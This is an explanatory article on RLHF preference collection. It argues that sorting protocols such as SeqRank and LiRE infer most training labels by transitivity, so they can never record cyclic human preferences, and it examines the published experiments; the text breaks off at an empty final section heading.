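# Whether sorting-based feedback protocols hide intransitive human preferences from reward models

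## Background: comparisons, cycles and scalar reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI systems, chiefly language models, on people's judgements of their outputs. A person, called an annotator, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a single number, its reward. They then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards. Comparisons take time and money, so some projects use a sorting protocol, in which each choice determines the next pair to compare. This produces a ranked list of responses, and the reward model trains on every pair in the list, including pairs nobody compared.

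That shortcut assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Preferences that contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, are intransitive. A sort that has placed A above B and B above C skips the comparison between A and C, which is the only one that could reveal the cycle. Whether this does any harm depends on how often preferences really cycle and on what a reward model could have learned from the skipped comparison, which is surprisingly little for the standard kind of reward model.

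### From comparisons to a single number

The usual link between comparisons and rewards is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives it as the basis of the most common reward-model objective. In the Bradley–Terry model the chance that a judge picks A over B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

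Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so only the differences between rewards are meaningful.

Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a 2026 course on RLHF, derives the training loss from this. Good rewards are those that make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, so training should maximise σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) across the data. Taking logarithms and flipping the sign gives a quantity to minimise:

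loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.13 for a pair that the reward model orders correctly with a gap of 2, 0.69 for a tied pair, and 2.13 for a pair in the wrong order by 2. Each training step raises the chosen response's reward and lowers the rejected one's, most strongly where the order is most wrong. Some interfaces collect finer judgements than a simple choice (annotators for early versions of Claude used an eight-point scale), but Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of the same course that almost everyone reduces these to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

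Now suppose people pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each more than half the time. Then:

- A over B and B over C require r(A) > r(B) > r(C).
- C over A requires r(C) > r(A), which contradicts the first line.

This problem does not depend on the shape of σ. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, require only that the response a majority prefers gets the higher reward. They prove that, barring ties, such rewards exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) examines several more elaborate reward models, including models of whole rankings and models that add up scores for separate qualities, and finds that they all still assume transitivity because the final decision rests on a scalar.

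Liu and colleagues also show that checking three items at a time is enough to tell whether a set of preferences contains a cycle. In a longer cycle, y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3, and so on back to y1. If y3 beats y1, then y1, y2 and y3 already form a cycle. If y1 beats y3, removing y2 leaves a shorter cycle. Repeating this step always ends in a cyclic triad, a cycle among exactly three items.

Suppose an annotator compares each pair of three responses once, and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Each response wins once and loses once, so when all three rewards are equal, the upward and downward gradients on each reward cancel and the loss is at its minimum. The trained model therefore gives each response a 50% chance of winning any comparison with another. It would make the same predictions if the annotator had no preference between the responses, even if this annotator was certain of all three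 preferences.

A poor fit to the Bradley–Terry model is not, on its own, evidence of cycles, because the model also rules out many transitive patterns of preference. If people pick A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25) and the model predicts that they pick A over C 69% of the time. An observed rate of 55% would fit the model badly but would still be transitive.

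### Where observed cycles come from

A circle in the data can have three quite different causes.

The least interesting cause of recorded cycles is random error. If someone who ranks A above B and B above C misreads a response or presses the wrong button when comparing A with C, their recorded choices can form a cycle even though their actual preferences are transitive.

Another is pooling. Suppose three annotators each have a perfectly sensible ranking:

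| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Chloe | C | A | B |

Ann and Chloe prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A. The two-thirds majority preferences therefore form a cycle, although no individual's preferences do. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and it can arise even when nobody makes a mistake.

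Pooling one person's choices over time can also produce a cycle. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) describe a dissertation adviser who picks meeting places on campus. The adviser teaches on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, in a different building each day, and always picks the nearer place. Over many offers, the adviser chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time, which looks irrational if the day is ignored. The choices follow a strict order on any given day, and the cycle appears only when they are averaged over days.

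The remaining cause is a person whose own preferences cycle, at one moment and without error. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference-learning methods, traces this to different attributes dominating different comparisons. The table above shows how this could happen if its three rows stand for attributes instead of people. The responses then rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on tone, and C, A, B on brevity. Someone who always picks the response that is better on two of the three attributes will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, with a decent reason for each choice.

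The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Errors tend to average out as more people answer the same question. When a cycle comes from pooling annotators, no single reward fits the group, but one still fits each member, so modelling annotators separately would help. When one person's own preferences are cyclic, no scalar reward can represent them, even if that person is modelled separately.

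In theory, pooling people's rankings can easily produce majority cycles. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and Liu and colleagues find by simulation that about 6% of all ways of dividing a population among these rankings give a majority cycle. They also prove that, for any panel of three or more annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. They prove this both for annotators who draw their rankings uniformly at random and under the more flexible Luce model, in which better responses tend to rank higher.

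Under the Luce model in the second version, each response has a weight, and the chance that a random annotator ranks A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the population as a whole has no cycle, and a reward model could represent its preferences exactly. The cycles arise in the small panel's majority votes, and for a fixed set of responses with distinct weights they would become rarer as the panel grew. The theorem is therefore a good reason to expect cycles in the majority votes of a few annotators per pair, but a much weaker reason to think that no reward model could describe the public's preferences.

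### Two conditions on choice rates

People do not always answer the same question the same way, so any test of transitivity has to use frequencies. Here, p(A,B) is the proportion of times that people (or one person, asked repeatedly) choose A over B.

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least 1/2, then p(A,C) is also at least 1/2, so the majority choices do not cycle. Tversky (1969) used this condition as the test of transitivity in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the classic experimental paper on the subject, and held that inconsistency alone could not explain a violation.

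The triangle inequality is the condition

p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1.

It holds whenever each choice follows some transitive order, even if the order varies from one occasion to the next. To see why, fix one order and give each statement the value 1 if it is true in that order and 0 if it is false. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C, and the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If at most one of the first two statements is true, the sum is still at most 1. The average over all the orders is therefore at most 1 as well.

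The two conditions can come apart in both directions:

| Case | p(A,B) | p(B,C) | p(A,C) | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle sum | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step of a cycle at 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | fails | 0.8 | holds |
| The three annotators, or the adviser | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | fails | 1 | holds, just |
| Each step of a cycle at 70% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | fails | 1.1 | fails |
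| A second adviser | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | holds | 1.1 | fails |

A balanced cycle violates the triangle inequality only if people prefer each option to the next more than two thirds of the time. Otherwise, some mixture of ordinary rankings produces the same three rates, so more data on those rates cannot show whether any individual's preferences are cyclic.

The last row also comes from Regenwetter and colleagues. This second adviser looks more orderly than the first because its majorities rank the options A, B, C. But if A is nearer than B on 90% of days and B is nearer than C on 90% of days, then A must be nearer than C on at least 80% of days, and the adviser picks A over C only 70% of the time. On their account, only this adviser's rationality is in doubt, which is why they recommend the triangle inequality over weak stochastic transitivity. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative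 forced choice data* (2010), their technical companion paper, sets out the limits of the method. For up to five items, the triangle inequalities capture everything that a mixture of strict rankings implies. Six items require further constraints, for a full list of 910, and seven items require 87,472.

Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, argues that this settles little. Someone with one fixed order, A, B, C, might err on 10% of A–B questions, 10% of B–C questions and 30% of A–C questions. Their choice rates would be 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, the same as the suspect adviser's, even though their preferences are transitive. In Birnbaum's opposite example, someone spends a third of the time in the cycle A over B over C over A, a third in the reverse cycle, and a third in the plain order A, B, C. All three rates are then 2/3, which comfortably satisfies both conditions,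 though the person's preferences are cyclic two thirds of the time.

Birnbaum seems to be right about this, and the two camps' examples are compatible. If a person has one fixed order but sometimes answers in error, their long-run choice rates will satisfy weak stochastic transitivity as long as each error rate is below 50%, but unequal error rates can lead to violations of the triangle inequality. If the person's order varies and they make no errors, their choice rates can violate weak stochastic transitivity but never the triangle inequality. Real cycles may violate both conditions or neither. Choice rates alone are therefore not enough to distinguish these causes. Distinguishing them requires the pattern of answers from the same person, including answers to the same question asked twice.

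### How many cycles error alone produces

Suppose an annotator's true order is A, B, C, and each of the three answers is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. Three two-way answers can come out in eight patterns, and two of those are cyclic:

- A over B, B over C, C over A takes one mistake, on the A–C question. Its probability is (1−e)²e.
- B over A, C over B, A over C takes two mistakes, on the other two questions. Its probability is e²(1−e).

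If an annotator with transitive preferences errs independently on each comparison with probability e, a triad will appear cyclic with probability e(1−e)² + e²(1−e) = e(1−e). That is 9% at an error rate of 10%, 16% at 20%, and 25% for coin flips. Five responses contain ten triads, so an annotator with a 20% error rate would produce 1.6 cyclic triads per set of five on average, if all ten pairs were compared. Cycles in annotation data therefore suggest intransitive preferences only if they occur more often than errors alone would produce.

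The baseline is easy to estimate roughly. If each answer is a mistake with probability e, an annotator who answers the same question twice gives different answers when exactly one is a mistake, which happens with probability 2e(1−e). The expected rate of cyclic triads is half this reversal rate. If annotators reverse themselves on 18% of repeated questions, then e is 0.1 and error alone should make 9% of triads cyclic. Birnbaum's version of this method requires the repeats to fall within one short session, because people may change their minds over longer gaps. Regenwetter and colleagues object to the approach when people's choices split almost evenly, because it must then count much ordinary wavering as error. They point to one analysis that needed error rates above 25%.

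There are some other traps here:

- The 16% figure assumes that the A–C question is as hard as the other two. Usually it should be easier, since A and C are further apart. In a Bradley–Terry model with 80% agreement on each neighbouring pair, agreement on A over C is 94%, and the cyclic rate drops to 7.5%.
- With equal errors of 20%, the one-mistake cycle is four times as common as the two-mistake cycle. A surplus of cycles in one direction is thus not proof that the cycles are real, though researchers have read it that way.
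- Error hides real cycles as well. Someone who truly cycles and errs 20% of the time produces a cyclic triad in only 52% of attempts.
- The number of cyclic triads is a poor measure of how far preferences are from an order. Regenwetter and colleagues take 102 items in perfect order and reverse a single pair. If the two items are two places apart, this makes one cyclic triad. If they are the first and the last, it makes 100.

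Individual cycles can still be real. After allowing for error in this way, Birnbaum still found intransitive patterns in 7 of 22 people at least part of the time.

### What can still come out on top

Preferences can contain a cycle and still have a best response. A Condorcet winner is an item that beats every other item in direct comparison, and there is never more than one. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3 and y3 beats y1, while y4 beats all three by margins of 51% to 53%. Here y4 is the Condorcet winner, even though no set of rewards can reproduce all of these majorities.

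When no Condorcet winner exists, the Smith set is used instead. It is the smallest group of items whose members each beat every item outside the group. If y4 lost to the other three instead of beating them, the Smith set would be y1, y2 and y3. When a Condorcet winner exists, the Smith set contains only that item. Without ties, the Smith set never has exactly two members, because one would beat the other and would therefore be a Condorcet winner.

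So a cycle at the bottom of the list may matter little when the purpose of training is to find good responses, whereas a cycle at the top leaves "the best response" undefined. Even without cycles, a reward model can fail to rank the Condorcet winner first. Suppose annotators prefer A to B and A to C 51% of the time, and B to C 95% of the time. These preferences are transitive, with A on top. But if annotators compare every pair equally often, B wins more comparisons in total than A, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives B the highest reward.

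## How sorting protocols turn a few judgements into many training pairs

The two sorting protocols with the fullest published descriptions come from robotics, where people compare short clips of a robot's behaviour, called trajectory segments. In both protocols, people still judge which of two clips is better, and only the way the program picks the next pair changes. The program then adds an inferred label for every pair whose order follows from the answers so far.

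### SeqRank: each newcomer meets one earlier item

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed a protocol called SeqRank. Ordinary pairwise collection uses 2N segments to get N labels from N judgements. SeqRank uses only N + 1 segments for the same number of judgements, because the annotator compares each segment after the first with one they have already seen. In sequential comparison, this is the segment that arrived just before. In root comparison, it is the best segment so far.

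Every training pair beyond the N direct answers depends on the paper's stated assumption that, for any three segments, "if σi ≻ σj and σj ≻ σk, then σi ≻ σk" (≻ means "is preferred to").

The paper illustrates this with ten segments whose true rewards, in order of arrival, are 2, 5, 1, 8, 6, 4, 3, 7, 9 and 10. Each version needs nine answers.

- Under sequential comparison, the program can infer labels only while the rewards keep falling or keep rising. The run 8, 6, 4, 3 takes three answers and gives six labels, and so does the run 3, 7, 9, 10. The other three answers imply nothing further. The total is 15 labels.
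- Under root comparison, 5 beats 2 and then 1. When 8 beats 5, it also gets inferred wins over 2 and 1. Segments 6, 4, 3 and 7 each lose to 8 and add one label apiece. Then 9 beats 8, which puts it above all eight earlier segments, and 10 does the same to all nine. The total is 26 labels.

That order of arrival favours root comparison because the two best segments come last. In a random order, the nth segment is the best so far with probability 1/n, in which case it is labelled better than all n − 1 earlier segments. Otherwise it loses to the current best and adds one label. The expected gain is (n − 1)/n + (n − 1)/n, which approaches 2 labels per answer as n grows. Nearly all the inferred labels are therefore added when a new segment becomes the best, and each such batch depends on one answer. If a mediocre segment beats the current best because of a labelling mistake or a real cycle in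 the person's preferences, the program records it as better than every earlier segment.

For sequential comparison, Hwang and colleagues derive 1/(e − 2) ≈ 1.392 labels per answer. This looks slightly too low, though the difference has no practical importance. A stretch of k consecutive segments rises or falls steadily with probability 2/k!, and summing this over all k from 2 onwards gives 2(e − 2) ≈ 1.437. With four segments, the average over all 24 orders is 3.75 labels, whereas the paper's recurrence gives 3.72. The recurrence treats the segments after each turn as a fresh random order, which is incorrect because the segment at the turn is unusually good or unusually bad.

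The support for the assumption is a more consequential problem. Hwang and colleagues cite Regenwetter and colleagues for the transitivity of human preferences, but Regenwetter and colleagues allow a person's order of preference to change from one occasion to the next, whereas SeqRank combines answers from different occasions. The dissertation adviser from the previous section might choose A over B on Monday and B over C on Wednesday. SeqRank would then infer A over C, even though the adviser chooses C over A on two teaching days out of three.

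### LiRE: a full list by binary insertion

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, went further and built complete ranked lists. Their method, LiRE, also accepts a third answer, "equally good". The list is a series of groups from worst to best, and segments in the same group count as tied. To insert a new segment, the program follows these steps:

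1. It shows the annotator the new segment next to a member of the middle group.
2. If the annotator calls them equal, the new segment joins that group and the search ends.
3. If the new segment is worse, the program repeats the comparison within the lower half of the list. If it is better, the program uses the upper half.
4. When no groups remain to search, the new segment forms a group of its own at that point.

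This takes at most three answers in a list of seven groups. Once the list is complete, LiRE trains its reward model on every pair in it, labelling each pair "better", "worse" or "equal" based only on which groups its two members belong to.

The saving grows with the length of the list. Suppose there are 100 items and no ties. Placing the second item takes one comparison, the third and fourth take at most two each, the next four at most three each, and so on, up to seven each for the last 36. The total is at most 1 + 4 + 12 + 32 + 80 + 192 + 252 = 573 comparisons. The finished list implies labels for 4,950 pairs, so at least 4,377 of those labels are for pairs that nobody compared.

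If a protocol yields x labels per answer, the inferred share is 1 − 1/x:

| Protocol | Labels per answer | Share inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | 1 | 0% |
| SeqRank, sequential (published theory) | 1.392 | 28% |
| SeqRank, root (theory, many segments) | 2 | 50% |
| Full sort of 100 items, no ties | at least 8.6 | at least 88% |
| LiRE, as measured | 11.33 | 91% |

The LiRE figure comes from simulations in which Choi and colleagues allowed 100 answers per list before starting a new one. It is surprisingly high for such short lists, mostly because of ties. With no ties, 100 answers would sort roughly 27 segments, giving about 350 pairs. A tie ends the search for a segment's place early, so LiRE's lists held about 47 segments on average, in about nine groups, and gave more than 1,100 pairs. LiRE's efficiency therefore depends at least as much on its rule for ties as on binary search.

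Merge sort and quicksort would also produce such a list, as Choi and colleagues point out. Merge sort joins short sorted lists into longer ones and has the same maximum of 573 questions for 100 items. Quicksort compares all the other items with one item, the pivot, then sorts the two resulting piles the same way, and it averages about 648 questions. Choi and colleagues prefer binary insertion because it needs fewer answers when part of the list already exists. But with binary insertion, each question has to wait for the previous answer, so several annotators can't easily share a list. Quicksort has less of this problem because comparisons with the same pivot don't depend on each other. *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?* (2025) uses this property to rank search results with a language model as judge, and reports a setting in which larger batches cut the number of model calls from 129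 to 14 for the same 249 comparisons.

### Why the answers can never contain a cycle

All of these protocols are efficient because they skip any comparison whose result can be inferred from earlier answers by transitivity. Any protocol that does this will record no cycles, even if the annotator's preferences contain them.

To prove this, suppose the recorded answers contained a cycle, in which x1 beats x2, x2 beats x3, and so on down to xk, which beats x1. The numbering can start anywhere in the cycle, so let "xk beats x1" be the last of these answers to be recorded. By then the program already had the chain x1 over x2 over … over xk, which places x1 above xk. It would not have presented that pair for comparison, so the answer can't exist.

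If the direct answers contain no cycle, neither does the completed list, because the inferred labels add only what the chains already imply.

The proof assumes nothing about the annotator. Someone who answers every question by tossing a coin will still produce a ranked list of 100 items and 4,950 consistent labels. The absence of cycles in a sorted dataset is therefore a product of the sorting algorithm, not evidence that people's preferences are transitive. In SeqRank, every question involves a segment that the annotator has never seen before, so no answer could contradict an earlier one.

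The guarantee covers one pass. Maystre and Grossglauser (2015), in *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning*, recommend sorting the same items repeatedly, since errors can spoil any single quicksort. They found that this matched the best methods for choosing comparisons at a tiny fraction of the computing cost, and they proved favourable guarantees for quicksort when the errors follow the Bradley–Terry model. Different passes can ask about different pairs, so the pooled answers from several passes can contain cycles even though no single pass does. SeqRank and LiRE make one pass. (Later questions about pairs that the list has already ordered, called check comparisons, would have a similar effect.)

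### Three items and one wrong label

Consider an annotator who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, firmly and without error. After any two answers the sort is finished:

| Questions asked | Ranked list | Inferred label | What the annotator prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C | A over C | C over A |
| B–C and C–A | B, C, A | B over A | A over B |
| C–A and A–B | C, A, B | C over B | B over C |

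Two of the three labels are right, and the inferred one is always wrong. The choice of questions determines which preference the program overwrites and which item ranks first, and it usually depends on something as arbitrary as the order in which the items arrived. LiRE's published algorithm first has the annotator compare a third item with the lower-ranked of the two already in the list. If A and B arrive first, C loses to B and goes to the bottom, so the list is A, B, C. If B and C arrive first, the same annotator produces the list B, C, A.

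Cyclic annotators also don't stand out as hard to sort. With three items, they always need only two questions, the minimum. Someone who ranks the items A, B, C may need a third. If the program asks about A–B and A–C, A wins both, and B–C is still open. In a cycle, every item wins once and loses once, so any two answers form a chain and the program never asks the third question.

A reward model trained on these labels will learn a definite order for the three items. If it had been trained on the annotator's three real preferences, it would have given the items equal rewards.

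### Ties need transitivity too

LiRE also assumes that ties are transitive: "if σi = σj and σj = σk, then σi = σk." It combines this with the rule for strict preferences and the assumption that annotators can always answer. When a new item ties with one member of a group, LiRE can therefore count it as equal to the rest of the group, better than everything in lower groups and worse than everything in higher ones.

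This is a strong demand, because people often call two things equal when they can't see a difference, and small differences add up. Someone may be unable to tell 20-second robot clip A from a slightly smoother clip B, or B from a slightly smoother clip C, yet easily tell A from C. Their indifference is then intransitive, even though their strict preferences contain no cycle.

LiRE's simulated annotator behaves this way. Choi and colleagues gave it the true reward of each segment, on a scale from 0 to 250, and had it declare a tie whenever two rewards differed by less than 12.5. If three segments have rewards of 100, 110 and 120, the annotator ties the first with the second and the second with the third, but strictly prefers the third to the first.

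What LiRE does with these three depends on which one the annotator sees when. Suppose 110 and 120 already share a group, and the program now inserts 100:

- If it compares 100 with 110, the annotator answers "equal", and all three end up in one group. The program labels 100 and 120 as equal, though the annotator prefers 120.
- If it compares 100 with 120, the annotator prefers 120, and 100 goes into a lower group. The program labels 110 as better than 100, though the annotator would have called them equal.

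At least one label is wrong either way. Groups can also keep growing, because 130 could then join through a tie with 120, and so on upwards. The harm is probably modest here, since the wrong labels involve segments of similar quality, and a label that separates 110 from 100 is correct by the true reward. But a protocol that gets so many of its labels from ties should also check whether ties are transitive, and the usual searches for cyclic triads cover only strict preferences.

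Choi and colleagues varied the threshold for calling a pair equal. LiRE performed better when the simulated annotator called fewer pairs equal, and on one task, with a threshold of 25, it did little better than training on independent pairs. They attribute this to the information lost when answers are coarse. Mislabelled ties may also have contributed, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

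### Rankings in one step, and what language-model developers do

The best-known use of full rankings in language-model training involved no sorting algorithm. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked each annotator to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that this was meant to speed up collection, and that each ranking yielded every pair it implied, from 6 pairs for four responses to 36 for nine.

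These pairs are less independent than their number suggests. When OpenAI shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response appeared in as many as eight separate updates. OpenAI fixed this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example. Anyone who trains on a sorted list should expect the same problem, because 4,950 labels derived from 573 judgements provide less evidence than 4,950 separate judgements would.

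In a one-step ranking, unlike in a sort, the annotator sees all the responses together and may well compare A with C directly, so the share of labels that are inferred is unknown. But the annotator can submit only an order. Someone who notices that their preferences are circular can't record that, and has to submit an order that contradicts at least one of them.

Few public sources from 2025 and 2026 describe sorting in language-model training. According to *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), a common practice with human annotators is to generate a few responses per prompt and label either one pair or all pairs. People still produce full rankings for evaluation. In *EditScore* (2025), pairs of experts ranked five edited images at a time, and the researchers split the rankings into pairwise comparisons to test reward models. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) invokes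 transitivity to turn experts' three-way rankings of reports into pairwise verdicts.

When rankings are used in training, the judge is usually another AI model, and the ranks often serve directly as rewards, with no reward model in between. *RankBuffer* (2026) is the most similar method to LiRE. For each prompt, it keeps an ordered list of earlier responses, initially four. An AI judge reads this list and decides where each of eight new responses belongs. If several fall in the same gap, the judge ranks them against each other. Responses in different gaps are ordered by their place in the list, without a direct comparison, so any error in that inferred order goes directly into the training signal. On four benchmarks, the method performed nearly as well as the best competing ranking method, while the judge processed less than half as much text.

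*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a knockout tournament instead. An AI judge first compares every response with one reference response to roughly seed the bracket. With eight responses, the whole process takes 14 comparisons, while comparing all pairs takes 28. On travel-planning tasks, the trained models won 32.5% of comparisons with a fixed baseline, almost the same as the 32.9% they reached when the judge compared all pairs. Unlike a strict sort, this design can record a cycle, because a response that lost to the reference may later knock out one that beat the reference. The cycle is lost when the method converts the results into ranks. *ArenaFlow* (2026) uses the same tournament.

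Other recent work relies on one-step rankings by AI judges. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) describes a procedure that converts a judge's ranking into evenly spaced rewards from 1 down to −1. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model ranks three to five images of a robot's progress at once. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) trains language models on graphs of ranked responses and criticizes ordinary pairwise training for ignoring transitivity.

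Several developers avoid inferred labels altogether. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) arranges 16 responses in a circle, has an AI judge compare each with the next, and averages the two scores each response receives. This takes 16 comparisons instead of 120, and because the last one closes the circle, the judgements could in principle form a cycle of length 16. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) goes back to comparing all pairs, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes comparing each response with a fixed anchor response. These choices are possible because AI judgements are inexpensive, so the case for sorting is strongest when a person has to make every judgement.

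### What the experiments tested

Hwang and colleagues tested SeqRank on six tasks from Meta-World, a suite of simulated jobs for a robot arm, with ten training runs per task. Each method got the same number of answers, and the figures are average success rates in per cent:

| Task | Answers | Independent pairs | Sequential | Root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 10,000 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 97.6 |
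| Door open | 10,000 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 97.8 |
| Drawer open | 20,000 | 65.3 | 72.0 | 89.9 |
| Sweep into | 10,000 | 68.4 | 55.7 | 88.0 |
| Window open | 1,000 | 55.9 | 66.1 | 70.7 |
| Hammer | 10,000 | 31.0 | 30.8 | 48.8 |

The average success rate across tasks is 66% with independent pairs, 67% with sequential comparison and 82% with root comparison. Results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations above 40 points in several cases. It is also unclear how much of the gain from root comparison comes from its inferred labels, because the method also changes the direct questions, every one of which includes the best segment so far.

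LiRE's comparisons also mix two changes, but Choi and colleagues report enough to pull them apart. Besides building lists, LiRE replaces exp(r) with r in the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the chance of A beating B is r(A)/(r(A) + r(B)). (This still gives each segment one number, so it can't represent cycles either.) With 500 simulated answers on eight Meta-World tasks, the average success rates work out as follows:

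| | Usual formula | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | 40% | 54% |
| LiRE's lists | 46% | 75% |

With the usual formula, lists add only about 5 points, but this understates their value because the reward models had not finished learning. When Choi and colleagues trained them for 5,000 rounds instead of 300, still using the usual formula, lists raised the average from 57% to 75%. Longer lists also helped. On a lever-pulling task, success rose from 70% with independent pairs to 96% with 100 answers per list, and to 99% with all 500 in a single list.

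These are impressive gains, and they show that inferred labels are valuable when they are correct. SeqRank's simulated annotator prefers whichever segment has the higher true reward, so its preferences are transitive and every inferred label matches the answer it would have given. LiRE's annotator differs only in how it treats near-ties. Such experiments can measure the benefit of assuming transitivity when it holds, but not the harm of assuming it when it doesn't.

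Choi and colleagues also tested LiRE with noisy answers. They reversed each strict answer with a probability of up to 30% and turned ties into strict preferences at the same rate. LiRE lost less performance than training on independent pairs. On the lever task, LiRE with 30% noise beat independent pairs with no noise. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is robust when transitivity fails.

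It is good evidence of robustness to slips, but not to cycles. When answers are flipped independently 30% of the time, the annotator still picks the better segment in any strict pair 70% of the time, so collecting more answers makes the correct order clearer. An annotator with truly cyclic preferences gives the same three incompatible answers every time, and no order agrees with all three, however many more answers are collected. The scoring method can't test for cycles either, because success at pressing a button or closing a box is defined independently of anyone's preferences, whereas cyclic preferences would leave no true reward to score against.

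Tests with real people could in principle do better, and both papers include one. Hwang and colleagues recruited 35 participants to train a simulated cheetah to run. Five trained it from scratch with 200 answers, and the other 30 adjusted a pre-trained model with 20 answers. In the runs from scratch, root comparison produced 48% more reward than independent pairs, and sequential comparison 39% more. Participants rated their satisfaction at 3.9 out of 5 for root comparison, 3.0 for sequential comparison and 2.2 for independent pairs. Several said it was convenient to compare each clip with their current favourite. That is an advantage in long annotation projects, and it doesn't depend on inferred labels.

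In LiRE's smaller human test, one of the paper's authors gave 200 answers for each of three methods on a single button-pressing task. With the usual formula, LiRE succeeded 78% of the time, SeqRank 41% and independent pairs 38%. With the linear formula, the figures were 91%, 74% and 43%.

Neither test provides much evidence about cycles. "Run faster" and "press the button" each have one obvious measure of progress, so people have little reason to judge different pairs by different standards. Both tests also measured how well the robot performed, which doesn't show how many of the inferred labels the participants would have rejected. A more demanding simulation would use an annotator whose preferences cycle by design, such as one who picks whichever response is better on two of three attributes, and compare every inferred label with that annotator's own answer.

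Choi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that LiRE relies on transitivity, and that "transitivity violations can occur even with noiseless labels in real-world applications." They say other preference-based methods share this problem, which remains a challenge for scalar reward models. One possible remedy they suggest is to ask about several dimensions separately and build a ranked list for each. This would suit the annotator who weighs accuracy, tone and brevity, because that person's preferences are transitive on each attribute. It would require about three times as many answers, and the developer would still need a way to combine the three lists other than adding up the scores, which would produce a single ranking again.

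## What forcing a consistent order discards and what it cleans up

### What a sorted list still gets right

A sort that hides cycles still captures many of the annotator's preferences correctly. If an annotator never reports a tie or makes a mistake, binary insertion produces a list in which they have directly compared each adjacent pair and preferred the higher item, even if their preferences contain cycles.

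This follows from how each search ends. The program narrows down where a new item could go until one gap remains. By then, the annotator has preferred the item just above the gap to the new item, and the new item to the one just below (at either end of the list, only one of these applies). Inserting the new item separates two old neighbours and creates two new pairs, both of which the annotator has compared. None of this requires transitivity. Graph theorists use the same procedure to find a path through a "tournament", a set of items in which every pair has a winner. *New Algorithmic Approaches for Computing Optimal Network Paths* (2009) describes it and adds that merge sort and quicksort also work when there are cycles. *Frenetic steering in a nonequilibrium graph* (2022) also notes that binary sorting doesn't need transitivity for this.

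The Smith set is the smallest group whose members each beat every item outside it. Its members all come first in the sorted list, so any Condorcet winner is at the top. If an outsider ranked above a member, then somewhere in the list an outsider would sit directly above a member. The annotator would have compared those two and preferred the outsider, which is impossible because members beat all outsiders.

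The same argument applies to the items left after removing the Smith set, and so on until none remain. This divides the items into tiers, each a single item or a cyclic group, and the list has the tiers in the right order. An inferred label can therefore be wrong only when both items are in the same cyclic group. SeqRank doesn't build a full list, but the same is true of its labels, because each inferred label rests on a chain of direct wins and no such chain leads from a lower tier to a higher one.

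The order within a cyclic group is arbitrary. *Extension of Hyperspace Selections* (2023) cites Rédei's theorem that the number of lists in which every item beats the next is always odd. Transitive preferences allow exactly one such list, and a cyclic triad allows three. The members of a larger cyclic group can always be arranged in a circle in which each beats the next, and starting the list at a different point in the circle puts a different member on top.

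When preferences form a cycle, the order of questions determines which ranking comes out, and somebody could exploit that. *Agenda-manipulation in ranking* (2020) studies a committee chair who chooses which pairs to put to a vote when the final ranking must be transitive. Suppose the chair wants the order 1, 2, 3, and the majority prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. The chair calls a vote on 2 against 3, then one on 1 against 2. Transitivity then places 1 above 3, so the chair gets the whole order without holding the vote on 1 against 3, which 3 would win. The paper proves that, with a strategy based on insertion sort, the final ranking matches the chair's preference on every pair where the majority shares it.

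Annotation projects can accidentally introduce a bias similar to the one a manipulative chair creates deliberately. Under LiRE's rule, whichever item of a cyclic triad arrives last always goes to the bottom. A project that always inserted its newest model's response last would therefore penalize that model in every such triad. Shuffling the order of arrival removes the bias, but each list remains just as arbitrary.

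### Large groups, ties and slips

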